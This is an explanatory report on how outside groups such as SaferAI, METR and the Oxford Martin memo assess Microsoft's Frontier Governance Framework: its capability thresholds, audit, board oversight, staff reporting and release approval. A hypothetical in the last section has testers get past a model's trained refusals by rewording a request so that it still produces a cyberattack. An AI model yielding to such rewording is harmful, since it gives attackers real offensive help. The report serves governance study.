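# Outside assessments of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

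## What Microsoft's framework commits the company to

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is the company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. It covers the dangerous abilities Microsoft tests for, the ratings it gives, the safeguards it adds and the people who may approve a release. Several AI developers have such a policy, generally called a safety framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document with the same title.

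Microsoft published the first version of its framework in February 2025 to keep a voluntary promise it had made in Seoul nine months earlier. It published a revised version in February 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Microsoft among the signatories, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

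An unofficial copy of the full text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, the first five of which concern risk. Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its models throughout their life, including before release, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also promised to describe the safeguards and security measures it would use to reduce risk, and to say in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. In the fifth paragraph, each signatory promised to keep investing in this work.

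The remaining three commitments concern accountability. Signatories agreed to assign roles and resources to meeting their commitments, and to report publicly on how they do so, except where publication would raise the risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsider takes part.

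The text lets companies define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting of use, so long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. It does not name any body to check compliance, or any penalty. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany a voluntary commitment. In the same announcement, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, described the commitments as an acknowledgement that safety frameworks must help to address risks at the frontier of AI development.

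The only firm deadline was for companies to show that they had kept their word by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Redmond Channel Partner (2024), a trade magazine for Microsoft's resellers, placed that summit in February 2025. The list of signatories had grown by then. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records additions on 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* puts the total at twenty. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a research non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen, including Microsoft. Of the other six, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing, IBM had only summarised its existing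 practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on devices.

### One model's path through the 2025 version

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) applies to a new model if the company is optimising it for frontier capabilities or otherwise expects it to have them. It also applies if pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power. Microsoft acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities and has promised to revisit the threshold.

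The initial screening is the leading indicator assessment. Microsoft runs the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft uses these benchmarks as early indicators of weapons or hacking skills, not as direct tests of them. It expects a model with dangerous skills to show unusual general ability first, and it intends to move to more direct tests as they mature. It includes a benchmark only if even the best models typically score below 70 percent, since an easy test could not distinguish a leading model from an ordinary one. Microsoft screens models during pre-training, after pre-training and again before release. It then repeats the screening at least every six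 months, because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and new tools can make a finished model more capable.

Only a model that shows frontier capabilities moves to the next stage of the framework. Microsoft defines these in a footnote as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. The Seoul definition is wider because it also includes models that only match the leading ones. A model that does not meet Microsoft's definition is still covered by the company's ordinary Responsible AI rules, which apply to everything it builds.

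The next step is the deeper capability assessment, which rates the model low, medium, high or critical on each tracked capability, meaning each dangerous ability the framework provides a test for. The 2025 version has three: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with offensive cyberoperations, and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research unaided. Testers try to draw out the most the model can do. They may fine-tune it for the dangerous task, improve the prompts, connect it to tools or set several copies to work together, and they are supposed to match the resources a real attacker would have. Outside experts take part "as appropriate".

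Microsoft bases the rating on test results and on what the model adds to tools and information already available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also considers safeguards in the surrounding product and conditions in society that make harm more or less likely. The same test result can therefore lead to different ratings at different times. For example, a model that can explain a known technique may receive a lower rating once a free model can explain it equally well.

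The capability thresholds, the written descriptions of what a model must be able to do to get each rating, are in words. Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions because, it argues, they leave flexibility while the science is young. In condensed form they are:

| Rating | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives no answer, or only public information | Helps gather public information on threats; cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person under an hour |
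| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert developing a known threat | Partly automates single steps of low-level phishing, spoofing or social engineering for a low-skilled actor, but not their execution | Does software work worth a few hours of human labour, with a person stepping in when complex errors arise |
| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with, say, a science degree with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled actor in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does general work worth several days of human labour and corrects its own complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding at expert level |
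| Critical | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or greatly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a low-skilled actor in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-resourced expert use novel strategies against hardened targets | Automates AI research and development entirely, at a fraction of the human cost |

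A model that can help a moderately skilled attacker find and chain together undiscovered software flaws gets a high rating for offensive cyberoperations. A model with a high or critical rating in any of the three categories must go through further review and mitigation. If all three ratings are low or medium, Microsoft can release the model with ordinary safeguards.

Some mitigations protect the model against theft. A high rating requires security that would stop most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Microsoft restricts access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, in effect the model itself), encrypts them, and has testers try to steal them. For a critical rating, it promises its highest level of security but says the necessary practices need more work. They will probably include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network.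 Others limit misuse. Microsoft may train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for abuse, document what the model can and cannot do, or release it first to a small group of trusted users.

Microsoft then tests the model again and may release it only if it now rates low or medium on every tracked capability. A model that still rates high goes back for more mitigation. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause development and deployment until mitigation practices catch up. This is its counterpart to the last resort in the Seoul text. Microsoft repeated the promise in April 2025 in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, a questionnaire that AI companies answer voluntarily.

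If the second rating is good enough, both sets of results go to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, with a recommendation. The recommendation must make the case that mitigation has brought the model to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to find out everything the model can do. Microsoft then publishes information on the model's abilities, limits and risk classification, and on the relevant evaluations, leaving out anything that could help an attacker or expose commercially sensitive information.

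### The two versions

The change log in the first version dates it "[8] February 2025", with the day still in square brackets as if from a draft. The Paris summit opened on 10 February. The second version is dated only February 2026.

Signatories in Seoul had agreed to explain publicly any later change of approach, and Microsoft does so in the framework's change log. In the 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft calls the revision a one-year update and says it was prompted by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the completion of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework began as a voluntary promise and within a year had become partly a means of complying with regulation.

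### A company that sells other developers' models

Most safety frameworks come from companies whose products run on their own models. Microsoft develops its own models, but it also hosts and sells other companies' models and builds them into its products. OpenAI has been the most important of these suppliers. According to the summary in AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), Microsoft told the British government in October 2023 that it and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed frontier models before release. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* describes pre-release checks that covered both the OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft's own Phi models.

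Microsoft's balance between distributing models and developing them is shifting. In April 2026, VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* interpreted the release of three in-house speech and image models as a sign that Microsoft meant to compete on development as well as distribution. The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet that it is building an AI empire without OpenAI*, from the same month, noted that the $13 billion partnership was not ending. It also reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, thought frontier-class language models were another year or two away. Microsoft released seven more in-house models on 2 June, and Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, described the aim as "long term self-sufficiency".

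The flagship among them is a reasoning model, and its technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), allows a rough comparison with the 2025 version's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which some 35 billion are active at a time, and Microsoft trained the base model on about 33.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out the later reinforcement learning, and the 2025 version's other entry conditions did not depend on computing power. Microsoft AI claims parity with models of similar size and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, rather than with the strongest systems on the market.

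Microsoft sells both its own models and other developers' models on Foundry, its platform for building with AI. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* advertises a single bill and easy switching between models there. The distinction matters to an assessor because a rule about models that Microsoft trains may not cover a more capable model that it sells but did not train.

### Who assesses the framework

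SaferAI, a French non-profit, marked twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades whole companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers six domains, one of which is safety frameworks, and a new edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), appeared in July. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, including Microsoft's, without scoring them, and METR warns that inclusion in its index is not an endorsement. Policy analysts, journalists and other commentators argue particular points without a marking scheme. For example, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, included in METR's list of resources, criticises company frameworks in general for underspecified thresholds.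 The date of each assessment matters. SaferAI's report, for example, came out in December 2025, two months before Microsoft revised its framework, so its marks apply to the 2025 version.

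## Internal audit, board oversight and staff reporting

Microsoft relied on its existing internal auditors, board of directors and channels for employee concerns to check whether it follows its framework, instead of setting up a new body. SaferAI's assessment gave the framework some of its highest and lowest marks for this choice.

In the 2026 version of the framework, Microsoft states that its broader corporate governance procedures apply, "including independent internal audit and board oversight". It encourages all employees to report concerns about the framework, its implementation, or AI governance in general. They can use existing internal channels, anonymously if they wish, and those who speak up "are protected from retaliation".

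Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, set out SaferAI's marks for the 2025 version. Their quotation of the sentence on audit ends at "independent internal audit", with no mention of the board. Five of their criteria bear on the arrangements Microsoft already had:

| Criterion | Microsoft | Best mark among the other eleven | What earned that mark |
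|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 50% | Anthropic, 25% | Internal compliance reviews and independent validation of some risk assessments |
| External audit | 10% | G42, 90% | Yearly outside audits of compliance with the framework |
| Board committee on risk | 10% | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | A board-level committee with power over risk decisions |
| Staff reporting | 75% | Anthropic, 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation and a route to the board |
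| Published account of governance | 90% | OpenAI, G42 and Amazon, 75% | Sections describing named decision-making bodies |

These marks have little effect on the overall score SaferAI gave Microsoft, which was 18 percent. Internal audit makes up a tenth of SaferAI's governance mark, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so Microsoft's 50 percent for internal audit adds 1.25 points. Staff reporting and the published account of governance together add about one more point.

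### What the internal auditors would check

SaferAI's criterion is whether a company has an internal audit function involved in AI governance. Microsoft says it has an independent internal audit function whose remit includes the framework. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft only 50 percent because they could not tell whether its auditors review how well the company controls the risks of its frontier models or only whether staff follow the framework's steps. They recommended that Microsoft clarify this.

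Their glossary separates three things an audit may assess: whether the company followed its procedure, whether its mitigations work, and whether it identified and rated the risks correctly. Suppose Microsoft's testers rate a model medium for help with chemical weapons, when a more skilled tester could have drawn far more dangerous answers from it. An auditor who checks procedure looks for the capability assessment, the recommendation and the executives' approval, and finds them all in order. An auditor who checks mitigations finds little to examine, because a medium rating calls for only ordinary safeguards. Someone has to repeat or challenge the testing to discover the mistake. That takes knowledge of chemistry and of how to bring out a model's hidden abilities, which a corporate audit department may not have.

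The 2026 version would give such an auditor more information. Microsoft now requires evaluators to record their assumptions about the model, how robust their method is and any doubts about its validity. The corresponding sentence that Stelling and colleagues quote from the 2025 version lists only the capability, the method and the results. An auditor could compare the stated doubts with the final rating and ask why the company set any of them aside. Microsoft does not commit its auditors to making this comparison, set a schedule for audits, say who receives the findings or promise to publish a summary.

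Another problem with the marking is that a company could lose marks by admitting that its audits are narrow. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, promises independent internal audits "to verify compliance with our policy". In their main discussion of audit, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 only 10 percent, because verifying compliance is not the same as judging whether controls work. Microsoft left the scope of its audits open and received 50 percent. The scores also vary within the assessment. G42 has 25 percent in the overview of governance and 50 percent in an appendix, where Microsoft has 75 percent. Microsoft comes first in every set of scores, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

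SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's framework and does not try to measure the quality of the resulting process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn a high score by promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Conversely, Microsoft's auditors may have detailed unpublished instructions on frontier models, which the 50 percent score would not reflect.

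### Outside auditors

Microsoft scored 10 percent for external audit. The passage that Stelling and colleagues cite describes the value of learning from experts outside AI, such as chemists, biologists and measurement specialists, but does not commit Microsoft to an independent review. G42's 90 percent needs a caveat because SaferAI helped write that company's framework, which it discloses in its assessment.

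Even companies that score well on external audit mostly promise checks on procedure. Anthropic scored 75 percent for having an outside party review its compliance about once a year, but it limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The uncertainty over Microsoft's internal audit is therefore common in the industry. Because Anthropic states the limit of its review, though, readers know what a clean report would mean.

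The lack of an outside auditor matters more for Microsoft than for a company with precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that an auditor who verifies actual practice can hold a company to account even where its public commitments are loose. Microsoft deliberately keeps many of its commitments flexible, so without an audit, outsiders have little to judge it by.

Microsoft says more about outside testers in the 2026 version. It engages qualified third parties to evaluate models, sometimes with access to the model and sometimes by reviewing Microsoft's own tests. Internal experts independent of the development team decide when to bring them in, and Microsoft discloses their role "where applicable". A good outside tester could catch the mistaken medium rating in the example above. But the tester examines one model at Microsoft's invitation, while an auditor of the framework would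 also ask about the models Microsoft invited no one to evaluate.

### Board oversight

SaferAI's criterion for the board requires a committee of directors to oversee all decisions involving risk. Stelling and colleagues found no such committee in the 2025 version of the framework. They still gave it 10 percent because one could expect Microsoft's broader corporate governance to include the board. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less.

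The 2026 wording explicitly mentions board oversight, so that inference is no longer necessary. Even so, it seems unlikely to earn a much higher mark. Anthropic scored only 25 percent because it has no designated risk committee, even though its board approves changes to its safety policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI scored 90 percent for describing its directors' powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can examine the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports, and its board can reverse management's decisions. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

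Microsoft names no committee, no report to directors and no power they could use over a release. Under the framework, assessment documents go to the executives who approve the release, and there is no further step to the board. It is unclear whether directors would learn that a model had rated high before its release, after it, or only if something went wrong.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares five company frameworks, including Microsoft's 2025 version, with established risk management standards. It notes that the standards make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate body accountable for overseeing that work. Microsoft assigns the management role to named executives. The memo's example of the oversight role is OpenAI's board committee. The memo also finds little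 guidance on how companies that develop frontier models alongside many other products, such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, should divide these roles. The board of such a company has less time to oversee each model than the board of a company that sells little besides models.

### Staff reporting

Microsoft's 75 percent for staff reporting is easier to justify than its mark for internal audit, because Microsoft states what protection it offers. Stelling and colleagues credited Microsoft with an established whistleblowing mechanism that specifically covers the framework and offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI also received 75 percent, while OpenAI received 25 percent because its framework includes a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation.

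Reporting channels can catch failures that an auditor checking procedure would miss. In the hypothetical release above, a tester is the person most likely to know that the testing was weak. Using the existing compliance system has the practical advantage of a channel that already works, with staff who know how to handle a complaint.

Anthropic has made commitments on staff reporting that Microsoft's framework lacks. Staff can anonymously notify Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy, of possible breaches. They can report complaints about that officer to members of the board through a separate route. Anthropic has also promised not to impose contract terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Microsoft does not say in its framework who receives a report or what happens if it concerns the executives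 who approved a release.

Customers and other outsiders can also use Microsoft's channels to report problems with a model. Ziosi and colleagues cite Microsoft as a company that uses its reporting channels for serious incidents, and they call this a key part of managing frontier risk that general standards do not explicitly address. SaferAI gave the same framework zero for escalation procedures after an incident. These judgements can both be right, because receiving a report is different from deciding who must act on it. The 2026 version partly closes the gap, as it now describes investigations, reports to regulators and affected customers, and reviews after the event.

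The 2026 version also refers to Trust Code, an annual companywide course on responsible business practices, which Microsoft uses to encourage staff to speak up. Stelling and colleagues had found no direct mention of risk culture in the 2025 version and scored it 10 percent on that criterion. The course helps employees learn that reporting channels exist, but NVIDIA scored 75 percent for more specific practices, including safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of danger.

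### The case for and against using existing compliance

Microsoft argues that checks on individual models are necessary but not sufficient, and that its framework benefits from the company's wider governance programme. SaferAI's results give this argument some support. Stelling and colleagues rated Microsoft's published account of governance highest of the twelve companies, largely because it explains how the framework fits into that programme. They point out that banking, nuclear power and aviation have long used internal audit, risk officers and board committees, so AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new science. A company that combined the best governance commitments of all twelve would score 75 percent on governance, while the median score is 20 percent. Combining the best risk analysis commitments would yield only 28 percent, which may mean that the necessary methods do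 not yet exist.

Microsoft's results fit this pattern. The company scored above the median on governance (24 percent) and on safeguards and security, and below it on both identifying and analysing risks. An established compliance system can provide people to check the work and rules for reporting problems, but not a reliable test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Corporate experience does not guarantee a high score, even on governance. Microsoft scored 24 percent, well behind Anthropic's 49 and OpenAI's 35, although both are younger companies with less corporate machinery. Stelling and colleagues offer three possible reasons: frontier AI may need forms of governance that ordinary companies do not have; large companies may not have translated their experience into their frameworks; or they may face less outside pressure to be specific, particularly if their models are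 less capable. Microsoft's single sentence on audit and the board points to the second explanation, since a company that already has these functions could easily describe them.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a trade-off between international standards and company frameworks. International standards have a mature vocabulary, tested over decades in fields such as medical devices and aviation. They require organisations to justify their criteria, document their decisions and keep improving the system as a whole, which company frameworks often leave implicit. But standards tend to be abstract and were written for products with a known use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, a long time in AI development. The general safety guidance that the memo examined has no counterpart to Microsoft's leading indicator assessment, but it does call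 for evaluating risk before and after mitigation, as Microsoft does.

The memo recommends combining the two approaches, which would also give auditors a more definite standard to check against. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, so an inspector can compare a design with that number. Microsoft's thresholds depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", with no estimate of likelihood or severity, so even an expert auditor with a broad mandate could dispute a rating but would struggle to prove it wrong. The memo is not fully independent support for SaferAI's position, because three of its authors work there and one of them, Siméon Campos, also worked on the SaferAI assessment.

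Aligning a commitment with legal requirements can also weaken it. In the 2025 version, Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, which contributed to its 90 percent score for describing its governance. The 2026 version requires a discussion at least every twelve months. According to the change log, Microsoft adjusted the schedule to match regulatory obligations. However, Microsoft now promises to publish every material revision within 30 days of adopting it, whereas before it published updates "where appropriate".

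### What the certificates cover

In the 2026 version, Microsoft points to a catalogue of standards for which its products hold certificates, including ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO 27001 sets them for information security. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Microsoft also uses the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify companies against it.

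The certificates are evidence that outsiders have examined some of Microsoft's processes, and its sentence on internal audit provides no such evidence. But the certificates are for products. Microsoft claims only that it is aligning its practices with relevant standards for the framework itself, so the certificates are not the external audit that SaferAI looked for.

Certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 also don't measure what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues left that standard out of their detailed comparison because it governs an organisation's processes overall, and risk management is only one component. An assessor can confirm that a company assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects mistakes. But the certificate would be the same for a harmless model and one that could help a chemist make a nerve agent, if both went through the same certified process. Detecting the difference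 would depend on the deeper capability assessment.

ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are more relevant to one of the framework's concerns, the theft of a model's weights. Their value here depends on whether they cover the systems that hold the weights. For unreleased models, Microsoft also uses the security levels developed by the research organisation RAND as a benchmark.

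## Who can approve a release

In the 2025 version of the framework, the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme "(or their delegates)" make the final decision on whether to release a model after testing and mitigation. SaferAI's marks for this arrangement range from 75 percent to zero, largely because its criteria treat the power to decide separately from the power to object.

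### The officers and their delegates

Microsoft identifies the Executive Officers by their responsibility, gives no titles, and does not say how many there are or whether they decide together. The only AI governance title in the document is the Chief Responsible AI Officer, who reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. That person may well be one of the Executive Officers, but Microsoft does not say so. Neither version of the framework mentions the joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI that Microsoft described to the British government in 2023.

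The officers are responsible for AI governance, so the release decision appears to lie outside the product teams that want to launch the model. Stelling and colleagues explain that other high-risk industries value this kind of separation because it helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

The words in brackets weaken that protection. Microsoft sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require the delegate to be independent of the team that built the model. In the 2026 version, Microsoft does set such a condition for the staff who decide whether to involve outside testers, so the written rule for inviting a tester is stricter than the one for approving a release. Microsoft may have internal rules on delegation that fill the gap, but readers cannot tell from the framework.

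It is also unclear which models the officers review. They receive documents on the assessments before and after mitigation, but a model that testers initially rate medium needs no second assessment, and the threshold tables allow its release under the ordinary Responsible AI rules. The framework could mean that the officers see only models that were once rated high or critical, or that they see every model that has gone through the deeper capability assessment. In the first case, no executive would examine a model that testers had wrongly rated medium.

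### The three-part case

The officers must receive a recommendation that makes three claims, including that mitigation has brought the model to a low or medium risk level. Only this claim has a written standard, since the capability thresholds describe each level. But Microsoft lets raters consider safeguards in the surrounding product and conditions in society, so a team can argue for a lower rating without changing the model. In the 2026 version, Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its tracked capabilities but has not yet set rating levels for them, so a claim of low or medium risk has no agreed meaning for those two dangers.

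The recommendation must also include an argument that the model's "marginal benefits" outweigh any remaining risk. Microsoft does not define these benefits or say who must receive them, so additional revenue for Microsoft might count. It also does not explain how to compare them with a risk such as cyberattacks on a power grid. In one of its criteria, SaferAI asks companies that accept more risk than industries such as aviation or nuclear power to justify the difference, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies zero on this criterion.

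All three claims must hold, so even very large benefits cannot justify releasing a model that still rates high. Meta's rule looks looser. Stelling and colleagues quote Meta's promise to consider both risks and benefits for any model below its critical threshold, which includes models it rates high.

Microsoft's focus on "marginal" risk can also distort the comparison of risks and benefits. Microsoft discounts a danger if existing tools already pose it, but the same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose a free model can already write a certain kind of malware and is also a good programming assistant. A new model with the same skills adds little danger, but it also adds little benefit. Whoever writes the recommendation could take the free model into account when estimating the risk and ignore it when estimating the benefit, and Microsoft does not rule this out.

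The remaining claim is that the mitigations and documentation will allow secure and trustworthy deployment. The documentation is guidance for customers. It summarizes the evaluation results and covers the model's abilities and limits, prohibited uses, and remaining risks such as bias, which customers may have to evaluate for themselves. An officer can easily check that this guidance exists, but whether it makes the release "trustworthy" is a matter of opinion.

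The officers must also judge whether the recommendation reflects a good faith attempt to find the limits of the model's abilities and reduce its risks. This is a judgment of the staff's conduct, so a team that tested sincerely but badly would pass unless the officers had enough technical knowledge to see what the team had missed.

### SaferAI's marks for decision-making and challenge

The table gives the marks from the detailed scores that Stelling and colleagues published for the 2025 version.

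| Criterion | Microsoft | Best mark among the other eleven | Reason for Microsoft's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | 75% | xAI, 75% | Certain executives hold the key decisions |
| Protocol for release decisions | 75% | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Amazon, 75% | States the decisions, their basis and who makes them |
| Management risk committee | 0% | G42, 90% | No mention |
| Escalation after incidents | 0% | Anthropic, G42 and NVIDIA, 75% | No mention |
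| Executive risk officer | 25% | Anthropic, 75% | Chief Responsible AI Officer should be equivalent |
| Committee advising management | 0% | OpenAI, 90% | No mention |
| People who can challenge management | 0% | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | No mention |
| Risk reporting to management and the board | 25% | OpenAI, 75% | Senior management receives the assessment documents |

Microsoft came fourth of the twelve companies on decision-making, with 38 percent, and eighth on advice and challenge, with 13 percent. Risk managers often assign these functions to different people, so that decision-makers have to answer to colleagues who did not make the decision. Microsoft's framework covers the people who decide but assigns nobody to challenge them.

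Microsoft's 75 percent score for risk owners seems generous. The criterion requires a clearly defined owner for every key risk, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft specifies only "Executive Officers or delegates". Cohere, a Canadian AI company, states that its chief executive has delegated authority over risk to its Chief Scientist, yet it scored 10 percent. G42 lists the four posts on its governance board and scored zero. The main text of the assessment also describes Microsoft as the only company that explicitly designates risk owners and gives xAI 25 percent, but the detailed scores give xAI 75 percent, the same as Microsoft.

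The mark for an executive risk officer is also inconsistent. The detailed scores give Microsoft 25 percent for having a Chief Responsible AI Officer. The main text lists nine companies at zero and only Anthropic, G42 and Cohere above that, which puts Microsoft at zero. Zero is easier to defend if the question is who controls a release, because the sentence that earned the 25 percent gives this officer only the job of reviewing changes to the framework.

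Stelling and colleagues write that most of the frameworks are unclear about who has the final decision or a veto. They accept that leaving the final decision to executives preserves flexibility, but argue that it gives outsiders little basis for examining important decisions. This criticism only partly fits Microsoft, whose framework says who makes the final decision, though only by role, and gives nobody a veto.

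As with internal audit, these criteria barely affect the overall score. If Microsoft copied G42's board and earned the same 90 percent, the score would rise by about 1.4 points. METR's comparison does not show the gap, because it covers only whether a policy includes accountability, meaning an intention to set up internal and external oversight. All twelve policies meet that test, including Cohere's, which SaferAI gave 7 percent for governance.

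### Decision bodies at other companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which makes the decisions. The group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards, then judges how much risk remains and recommends next steps. Stelling and colleagues gave this committee 90 percent, but only 50 percent for its power to challenge management, because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership can also accept remaining risks. The group is therefore a weaker check than its 90 percent suggests, although it does make someone regularly responsible for forming a separate opinion.

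At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and deployment decisions and oversees the company's safety policy, including whether it has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision together after asking for internal and external feedback. Their decision then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before deployment. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Because an officer who approves a release is poorly placed to object to it, Anthropic's 75 percent for this post does not establish that it has an independent critic.

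G42's Frontier AI Governance Board comes closest to a conventional risk committee. G42 has promised to send the board and the company's executive leadership committee detailed evaluation results at least every six months. The board's members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Microsoft may consult people in similar posts, but its framework does not require it to.

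Anthropic's marks from SaferAI apply to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment period had closed.

Google DeepMind removed the names of its decision bodies during the assessment. Version 2.0 of its framework listed three: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues lowered its mark for advice and challenge. They still praise the company for the three councils in their summary of it. Microsoft could not lose marks in the same way because it had never named a committee. Its wording also lets it reorganise its executives without rewriting its framework.

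### A high rating and a launch date

Suppose Microsoft has trained a coding model and set a commercial launch date. In the deeper capability assessment, the model helps moderately skilled testers combine several previously unknown software flaws into a working attack, so it rates high for offensive cyberoperations. Engineers add abuse monitoring and train the model to refuse such requests. Three weeks before launch, testers find that rewording the request still produces the attack, so the model's rating stays high.

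A medium rating would now make release possible, so whoever assigns the rating has a great deal of power. Microsoft does not say who that is, and writes only that results "are used to assign" a score. The product team might argue that identity checks on customers make a successful attack unlikely, and the framework allows raters to consider such safeguards. The argument may be correct, but Microsoft does not assign anyone to test it.

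If the rating stays high, nobody can honestly make the first claim in the release case. The model goes back for more mitigation, and Microsoft has promised to pause if nothing works. Microsoft sets no limit on attempts and does not say who decides that mitigation has failed.

The Executive Officers might not hear about any of this through the framework, because they receive the assessment documents along with a recommendation to release, and in this case there is no recommendation. They would presumably find out through ordinary management channels when the launch slipped. Amazon has a more direct rule. Its evaluators must report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, whether or not anyone thinks the model is ready.

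Microsoft is stricter than OpenAI in one respect. OpenAI expressly allows its leadership to accept remaining risks, whereas Microsoft's officers can only approve or reject a recommendation, which must be based on a low or medium rating. A Microsoft executive who wanted to release a model with an acknowledged high rating would have no basis in the framework for doing so, and would therefore have a reason to push for a lower rating.

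One alternative is to give the model to a few trusted security companies on the launch date. Microsoft allows phased release to trusted users but does not say whether this needs the officers' approval or whether a model still rated high qualifies.

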